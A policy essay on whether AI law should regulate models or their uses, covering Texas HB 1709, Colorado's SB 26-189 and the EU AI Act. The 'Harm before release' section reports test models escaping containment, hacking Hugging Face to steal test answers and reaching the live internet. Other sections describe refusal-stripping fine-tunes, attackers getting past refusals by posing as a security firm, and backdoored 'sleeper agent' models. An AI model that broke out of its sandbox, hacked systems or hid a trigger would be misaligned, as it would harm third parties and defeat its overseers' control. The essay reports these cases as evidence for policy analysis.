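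Anthropic's safeguards give some idea of the burden on harmless uses. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these mistakes, but still barred work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic chose these safeguards itself, but a law requiring them would force every developer to accept the same trade-off. Critics of model rules need to say which kind they mean, because a law that only made developers publish a safety plan or report accidents would not block any requests.

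The critics could once point to broad agreement on open-weight models. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) sets out the common ground among 18 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The experts had no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They wrote that, for the vast majority of models, public access had not caused known harms greater than its apparent benefits. But they agreed that a small number of models, mostly future ones, might justify a more restricted release.

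One recommendation is to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and similar tools. Narayanan and Kapoor describe earlier work that applied this test and found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate images. Both assessments date from 2024. Anthropic now says that a model like Fable could cause serious damage in cybersecurity if it had no safeguards. The older evidence is a good reason to leave most open-weight models alone, but not to exempt every future model.

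### What regulators can measure

Another argument for regulating uses is that a legislature should write strict rules only where it has evidence of what causes harm. Lenders and employers keep records of their decisions, so an investigator can compare how they treat different groups. No similar record connects a technical property of a model to harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that machine learning research has not found that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, which used that threshold, mostly defended the threshold as a rough proxy. Narayanan and Kapoor call it fairly arbitrary.

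Evidence also exists for models, because developers can measure what a model can do before they release it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. This suggests that the new model needs stronger safeguards than the old one. Basing a general legal threshold on the test would be much harder, because each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. The scores also measure only ability, not how many people will try to misuse a model.

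Evidence about new uses is also poor. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can predict what people will do with increasingly capable models, and they think regulation of the most advanced AI should help governments learn about the risks. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell how well companies were detecting misuse of hosted models because the companies disclosed so little. They also pointed out that a developer does not want to discover a misuse it cannot prevent, and recommended that outsiders lead the testing.

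A shortage of evidence is therefore a good argument against setting detailed technical limits on models, but not against making developers disclose what they know. It is also less persuasive for risks that arise before release, when nobody outside the company has used the model and no record of use can exist.

### HB 1709 and the reach of a "decision"

Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest objection to rules on uses is that they can be more burdensome than rules on models, because they cover many more companies. By their count, five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, while a rule on AI in hiring could apply to almost any employer. They worry that managers would respond by adopting less AI, or by keeping every decision about it at the top of the company. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they argue that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come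 mostly from many people experimenting with it.

Their main example is HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which a Texas legislator introduced in December 2024. They say that lawmakers in at least a dozen other states have proposed the same basic framework. The bill defined a "consequential decision" as any decision with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or terms for, 13 kinds of service or opportunity, ranging from jobs, loans and housing to parole and voting. An AI system was "high-risk" if it was a "substantial factor" in such a decision. The bill required a company using a high-risk system to repeat its impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and to tell consumers which factors the system used.

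Ball and Ramakrishnan read "decision" as including the smaller choices that lead to a final one. Suppose a small business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and so influences who can apply. On their reading, the business might have to write an impact assessment for posting the advertisement, or for using a language model to help draft the job description.

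The bill's text partly addresses this. It exempted small businesses, so the employer in the example would have had no duties, though a larger one might. A "substantial factor" also had to be likely to alter the outcome and carry more weight than any other factor. A language model's help with a job description would rarely affect hiring that much. The advertising algorithm is a harder case, because if choosing who sees the advertisement is itself a decision about access to a job, the algorithm may be the main or only factor in that decision.

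Poor drafting made the bill's scope harder to predict. It exempted calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but tools that were not a substantial factor were not high-risk anyway, so the exemption removed almost nothing. The bill also counted employment decisions as consequential but defined "consumer" to exclude anyone acting in an employment context, which left it unclear whether job applicants were protected.

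Texas abandoned this approach. In March 2025, HB 149 replaced HB 1709, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, classifies the replacement as applying mainly to government, not private companies.

HB 1709 shows that a use rule can apply very broadly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue from the bill's wording and do not estimate what it would have cost. A comparison with SB 1047 also has to account for the bills' different purposes. The Texas bill was largely about discrimination, while the Californian one concerned catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2025). A rule on training compute would not have given rejected applicants an explanation of why a program turned them down.

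### Colorado's narrower replacement

Supporters of use rules reply that better drafting can solve the problem, and Colorado has tried it. Businesses criticised the state's 2024 law on high-risk AI for its broad duties to manage risks and assess impacts, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The Senate had passed the bill by 34 votes to 1, according to the legislature's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law's main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

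The new law handles the Texas hiring example much better. It does not treat advertising as a consequential decision, so posting a job on social media creates no duties. Drafting a job description creates none either, because the law covers only technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals. The law also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

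A tool that ranks CVs is still covered if the ranking affects who gets the job. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by a person with authority to overturn the result, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The tool's developer must tell the employer about its intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. The employer no longer has to write an annual impact assessment.

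Narrower drafting means that some people affected by an algorithm are not told about it. If a platform's algorithm shows a job advertisement mostly to young people, for example, older workers get no notice under the new law and may never know that the job existed. They would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law, and would find it just as hard to learn what happened.

Colorado's law is also broader than the Texas bill in one respect. The Texas bill would have covered a system only if it outweighed every other factor in a decision. In Colorado, the system's output need only affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The meaning of "trivial" was still unsettled in August, when the attorney general's draft rules offered both a low and a high threshold, according to a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. The law also has no general exemption for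 small businesses. Although Colorado has greatly reduced what each company must do, it may not have reduced the number of companies covered.

The law's costs and the protection it provides also depend on enforcement, which is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and until 2030 most companies will get 60 days to fix a correctable violation. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would take less than half of one extra employee's time.

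## Which risks can rules on use not catch?

A law like Colorado's applies when a company uses an AI tool for a purpose the legislature has covered. Supporters of model-level oversight say such a law can miss four kinds of harm. A model may do damage while its developer is still testing it, or criminals may ignore the law and use the model to do harm. The model may have flaws that no buyer can detect, and people may find uses for it that no legislator thought of. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and only part of it supports rules on models.

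### Harm before release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish open-weight models. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

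*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first, shut the intruder out and reported it to law enforcement. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had an internal alert on 19 July and discovered on 20 July that its own models were behind the attack, eleven days after it began and a week after it ended. OpenAI told the public the next day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

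The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. Nobody had asked the models to attack anyone. Rules on hiring, lending or medical AI would not have applied, because the models had no customer and were not part of a product. Even a rule that took effect at release would not have covered the prototype.

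Other developers had similar trouble that summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test wrongly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so the models had not escaped from anything, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026).

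OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some training for two weeks and adding new monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A second incident soon tested this procedure. On 20 September a model in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If the August procedure applied, staff should have stopped it within about 45 minutes of the breach. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that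 the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. That pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

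Breaking into a computer is already illegal, as defenders of use-level oversight can point out. But American computer-crime law generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the models to attack another company. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and the threat of such suits gives developers some reason to be careful. A victim has to know whom to sue, though, and Hugging Face could not identify the developer from its own investigation.

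The developers did pause voluntarily, which set their research back somewhat. They were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them reasons both to look careful and to hurry. The September delay is better evidence on this point than anyone's motives, because OpenAI had a sensible procedure and still took hours to stop the run. No outside body was responsible for checking whether the procedure worked.

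These incidents support rules on the developer's conduct. The same models in a properly sealed environment would have harmed nobody, so the important duties are to contain a model, watch it, stop it quickly and tell the people it has affected. A limit on training compute would not have achieved any of this. A duty to test every model's hacking ability before release, without rules on how to run the tests, could even have led to more incidents like the one in July.

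The model's abilities still matter because they determine how strong the containment has to be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that building and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI goes further and argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

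California's SB 53 has some duties of this kind, but it defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, which did not happen in July. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. In the first weeks, outsiders depended on what the two companies chose to publish. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing pressure on OpenAI to disclose more.

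### Criminals and released weights

A person who is willing to commit fraud will not stop because a statute or a licence also forbids using AI for it. For most crimes, this is a weak objection to use-level oversight, because the police can still investigate afterwards and courts can punish, which is also why laws against fraud are useful even though some people break them. The objection is much stronger for an attack that could kill thousands of people, since punishment would come too late, and for attackers whom no court can reach.

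The host of a model can sometimes stop such people when the law cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had got past the model's refusals by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. By then, the group had broken into a small number of its targets. Monitoring limited the harm but did not prevent it, and it worked only because the requests passed through Anthropic's servers.

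Nobody can monitor all the uses of a downloaded model, and the refusals that a developer trains into one are cheap to remove. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat to stop refusing harmful requests, which it already had the knowledge to answer. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor, and the largest version then refused only about 1% of the requests in two standard tests.

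For their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of models by filtering the training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full collection of text and others on filtered versions. To filter the text, they searched it for terms connected with biological threats, and in one version they then used a small classifier to select which of the matching documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

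The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Filtering therefore does much less to hinder someone who already has the right documents or connects the model to a search tool that can find them.

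Moonshot used a similar method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model released in October 2026, removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the new model's improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, twelve days after release.

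The difference probably arises partly because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, which a coding model must learn anyway, whereas facts about dangerous viruses are easier to separate from the rest of biology. O'Brien and colleagues also mostly measured whether small models knew certain facts, while Moonshot's test measured whether a much more capable model could carry out attacks. Filtering therefore may not work as well for biology in a large model as it did in a small one. Even so, the results make a general legal duty to filter training data look premature, because it could provide a useful safeguard in biology but very little protection against hacking.

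A more basic objection to restricting models is that they may not help criminals much. The best experiment on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of practical tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

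This is good evidence that a chatbot from 2025 could not turn an ordinary person into a virologist, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells in culture, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but their range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

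Models have also changed since the trial. Anthropic's warning about known weapons concerned Mythos 5.1, a much newer model, and users with a basic technical background. The warning is a company's judgement, not a trial result, so it doesn't contradict the trial. The trial supports leaving models from 2025 alone, but it can't settle what developers should do with the weights of models from late 2026.

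Restrictions also hinder people defending themselves. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, it first sent the attacker's commands to hosted models, including Anthropic's, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hosts can reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance, and OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. But a small company under attack may not have time to apply.

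This evidence supports a rule on release more than a rule on training. The decision to publish weights is the last point at which anyone can prevent a model's misuse by people outside the law's reach. A regulator could require a developer to test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards, and to compare the result with models that are already public. OpenAI did something like this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, found that the model was still weaker than its hosted model o3, and concluded that the model added only slightly to what other open-weight models could do in biology. A developer that got a worse result could keep the model on its own servers, where the law could require it to monitor for misuse. Such a rule would not affect most open-weight models, but it would do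 little to restrain developers in countries that did not adopt it.

### Flaws a buyer cannot see

Some of the people most concerned about flaws inside models have worried about harms such as discriminatory output, misuse of personal data and errors, rather than weapons. More than 50 experts and institutions with these concerns supported a brief that the AI Now Institute published in April 2023, *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. It argued that general-purpose models carry risks from their development into a wide range of applications, and that these risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". Its supporters wanted duties to begin with the original developer and opposed letting it escape them with a standard disclaimer.

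Later research supports part of this claim. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised from its training data, some containing people's contact details. The model almost never repeated such text in normal use, so an ordinary customer would have had little reason to suspect that it had memorised any. A company building on the model could block the researchers' method but could not remove the memorised passages.

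A hostile person can also plant a flaw. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against attempts to provoke it, some became better at recognising the real trigger, which made the flaw harder to detect. If someone had sold such a model to the maker of a coding assistant in 2023, the maker's tests would have shown nothing wrong. At the start of 2024, the flaw would have appeared in every product built on the model.

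Planting such a flaw may not require much access. Souly and colleagues, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Producing nonsense is a minor harm, however, and the study did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones. Hubinger's team planted its flaw deliberately and had full control of training. Both experiments show that a buyer's tests could miss a dangerous hidden signal, but neither shows that any company has sold a model with one.

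The 2023 brief overstates its case, however, because companies can deal with many of a model's flaws in the application. FoloToy's talking bear behaved better after the company added its own safeguards. Oversight of use can also improve models indirectly. Bias in a CV-screening tool shows in its results, and if the law punishes the employer for that bias, the employer has a reason to demand a better tool from the vendor, who then has a reason to demand a better model.

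That pressure depends on someone noticing the flaw. It works reasonably well when a flaw shows up in thousands of hiring decisions, but badly when the flaw appears only after a rare signal, or when the buyer is a small company with no bargaining power and no access to the training data.

Hidden flaws are therefore the best reason to regulate the model itself. Only the developer can check where the training data came from, search it for poisoned documents and retrain the model. The law could require developers to make these checks and to tell customers about faults they find later. These duties would make sense for an unremarkable model used in many hiring tools as well as for the most capable models, since a memorised address is just as private in either. They would therefore extend to companies beyond the few that SB 53 covers.

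Required testing would not catch every problem, though. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it hosted the model.

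### Uses nobody foresaw

A list of high-risk uses can include only uses its authors can imagine. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its list covered uses such as hiring and credit, and the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Models' abilities have surprised their developers too. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2021 that GPT-3 could produce simple programs, although they had not trained it specifically to write code. That discovery led to Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

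A legislature can regulate a new use only after someone has noticed the problem, and with companion chatbots, people had already come to harm by then. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of them. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, three years after the service opened.

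A rule on models might not have done better. Safety tests, like rules on use, cover only what someone has thought to list, so the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test for a use nobody has foreseen. Much of the danger in a companion chatbot comes from the product's design, such as the character it plays, how it keeps people talking and whether it lets children in. A compute threshold measures none of these. General law is more helpful, because negligence and product liability do not depend on anyone having listed the use in advance. The Florida suit relied on claims of this kind, and the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it.

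Wider use can reveal problems that tests miss, which is an argument for giving access in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. They encountered new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests and improved the model's training. Internal use is not automatically safe either, since OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it published this account. But a few hundred employees working under close monitoring can expose a fault with much less harm than use by the general public.

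After release, a host can look for new uses in its own records. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff can study patterns without reading what each person wrote. Using Clio, Anthropic found people asking Claude to interpret dreams and run games of Dungeons & Dragons. It also found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation obviously broke the rules. A developer that sees a new kind of use growing could warn regulators well before the first lawsuit.

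Unforeseen uses are therefore a reason to regulate what developers do after release, especially by requiring them to watch for new patterns of use and report the harmful ones. They are only a weak reason to set detailed standards for the model, because the people writing those standards have as much trouble predicting the future as the people listing uses. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because it gives a few companies a record of what hundreds of millions of people ask about, including their health and private lives. Summaries like Clio's reduce that intrusion but don't eliminate it.

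## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between models and applications?

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates both models and applications. Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have one set of duties, and companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring have another. The Act calls an application an "AI system" and uses "provider" for the company responsible for either a model or a system. Most firms that build on someone else's model, for example to make a CV-screening tool, are providers of the system but not of the model.

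### How a law about uses gained rules for models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted applications by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specified in its instructions and advertising. This worked for a program sold to rank CVs but worked badly for a model sold for no particular purpose, because the developer could avoid the heavier rules by not naming a purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, notes that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Council's first attempt was the 2022 plan that Engler criticised, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of what it called foundation models.

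In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for general-purpose models. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications, because the risks came from how people used AI and not from the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no penalties at first, but the EU could add them later if developers kept breaking the code. Two companies training large models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied against the model rules.

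Opponents, including an association of small technology firms, replied that most European companies would build on models rather than train them. Unless developers had binding duties, they argued, these companies would have to prove that their applications were safe without knowing enough about the models inside them. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to make the model duties binding, but reserved the heavier ones for the most capable models and let developers use a code of practice to show compliance.

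### Duties on every general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many kinds of application. It is hard for a company to tell from this definition whether its model qualifies, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation.

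The test has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model could count with less than 10^23. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A developer's duties apply once it puts the model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can do this by offering an API or a download, or by building the model into its own chatbot. The European Commission also counts internal use if the model is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU.

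Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to downstream developers, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Companies outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

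Model developers must tell downstream developers what tasks the model is meant for, which uses are forbidden, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. This information should be enough for downstream developers to understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own legal duties. A vendor of hiring software would learn something about a model it could never have inspected, but nothing about flaws that the model's developer had not found.

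Developers of some open-weight models have fewer duties. They do not have to prepare documentation for the authorities or downstream developers, or appoint a representative, if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The European Commission reasons that publication already makes these models transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data, so developers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of that data.

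The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies to get separate permission once they pass a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required such permission above 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there.

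### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It can consider the model's size, its test results and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access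 to it.

The European Commission asks developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. A developer that expects to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be well before training ends. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% and include the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute that trained a larger model whose outputs the developer used to teach a smaller one.

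A developer can argue that its model lacks advanced abilities despite the compute used to train it, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission also regards everything the same developer builds from one large training run as a single model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would therefore probably count as one model with systemic risk, and the difference between their safeguards would matter only when the Commission judged whether Anthropic had done enough to manage that risk.

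Article 55 contains the extra duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it from theft and attack.

These duties also apply to open-weight models, and they last for the model's whole life. The Act's model-level oversight covers the developer's conduct as well as the model, since a developer can breach Article 55 through poor security even if the model is typical of its class.

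### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the safety chapter covers threats from insiders as well as outside attackers and calls for controls such as multi-factor authentication.

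A company that signs the safety chapter must examine four dangers in particular: harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and send the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market. It also agrees to report incidents within deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

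Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do. Developers that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Code does not give signatories complete legal protection. According to the European Parliament, only official technical standards create a presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

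By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign, and that its head of global affairs argued the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

### Duties on applications

The rules for applications depend mostly on what the application is used for. The Act bans some uses, regulates others heavily, requires disclosure for a third group and leaves the rest alone.

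The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The ninth ban covers more than systems intended to make such images. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider also breaks it if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system's design or training and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of a general image generator could therefore break the law without advertising the generator for this purpose. A company that merely uses the generator breaks the ban only if it makes such material with it. The ban applies to applications, but a provider may have to change the model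 to comply. It also covers a harm that Narayanan and Kapoor found hard to assign to either the model or the application.

High-risk uses are legal but have the most demanding rules. They include AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, and a list of sensitive uses in fields including education, credit, policing and employment. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The employment entry also includes targeted job advertisements, which Colorado's law leaves out. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow procedural task, but not for one that profiles people, as tools that score applicants normally do.

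According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the main duties of a high-risk system's provider include managing risks and quality, keeping technical documentation and automatic logs, enabling human oversight, and achieving adequate accuracy. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the provider can do this without an outside inspector.

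Article 50 requires disclosure for some applications whether or not they are high-risk. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot, and companies have to label deepfakes. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect.

A company can also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, it takes on the full duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own brand on the system, substantially modifies it, or puts another AI system to a high-risk use. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, warns companies that use AI bought from others about all three. An employer that set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have the same duties as a company that sells hiring software. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to give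 the employer information and technical access, but according to the law firm Steptoe, it would not have to if it had expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

### A CV-screening tool built on a large model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^25 FLOP and publishes its weights in the EU in March 2026. A vendor downloads them, uses 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions, and sells employers a tool that ranks CVs.

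The model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the law presumes that it has systemic risk. Its developer must meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, even if it publishes the weights.

The vendor has no duties as a model provider, even though it fine-tuned the model with about 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it takes to train a small general-purpose model from scratch. Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The rough sign of such a change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here, a third is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, 133 times what the vendor used. If the vendor could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it would use a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold instead. That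 is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, still 33 times what it used.

A vendor that did cross the threshold would have to document only its own changes and training data under Article 53. But because the original model has systemic risk, the modified one would too, so the vendor would also have to meet the duties in Article 55.

The vendor is still the provider of the hiring tool, because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The employer is the deployer. The companies' main duties and starting dates are as follows:

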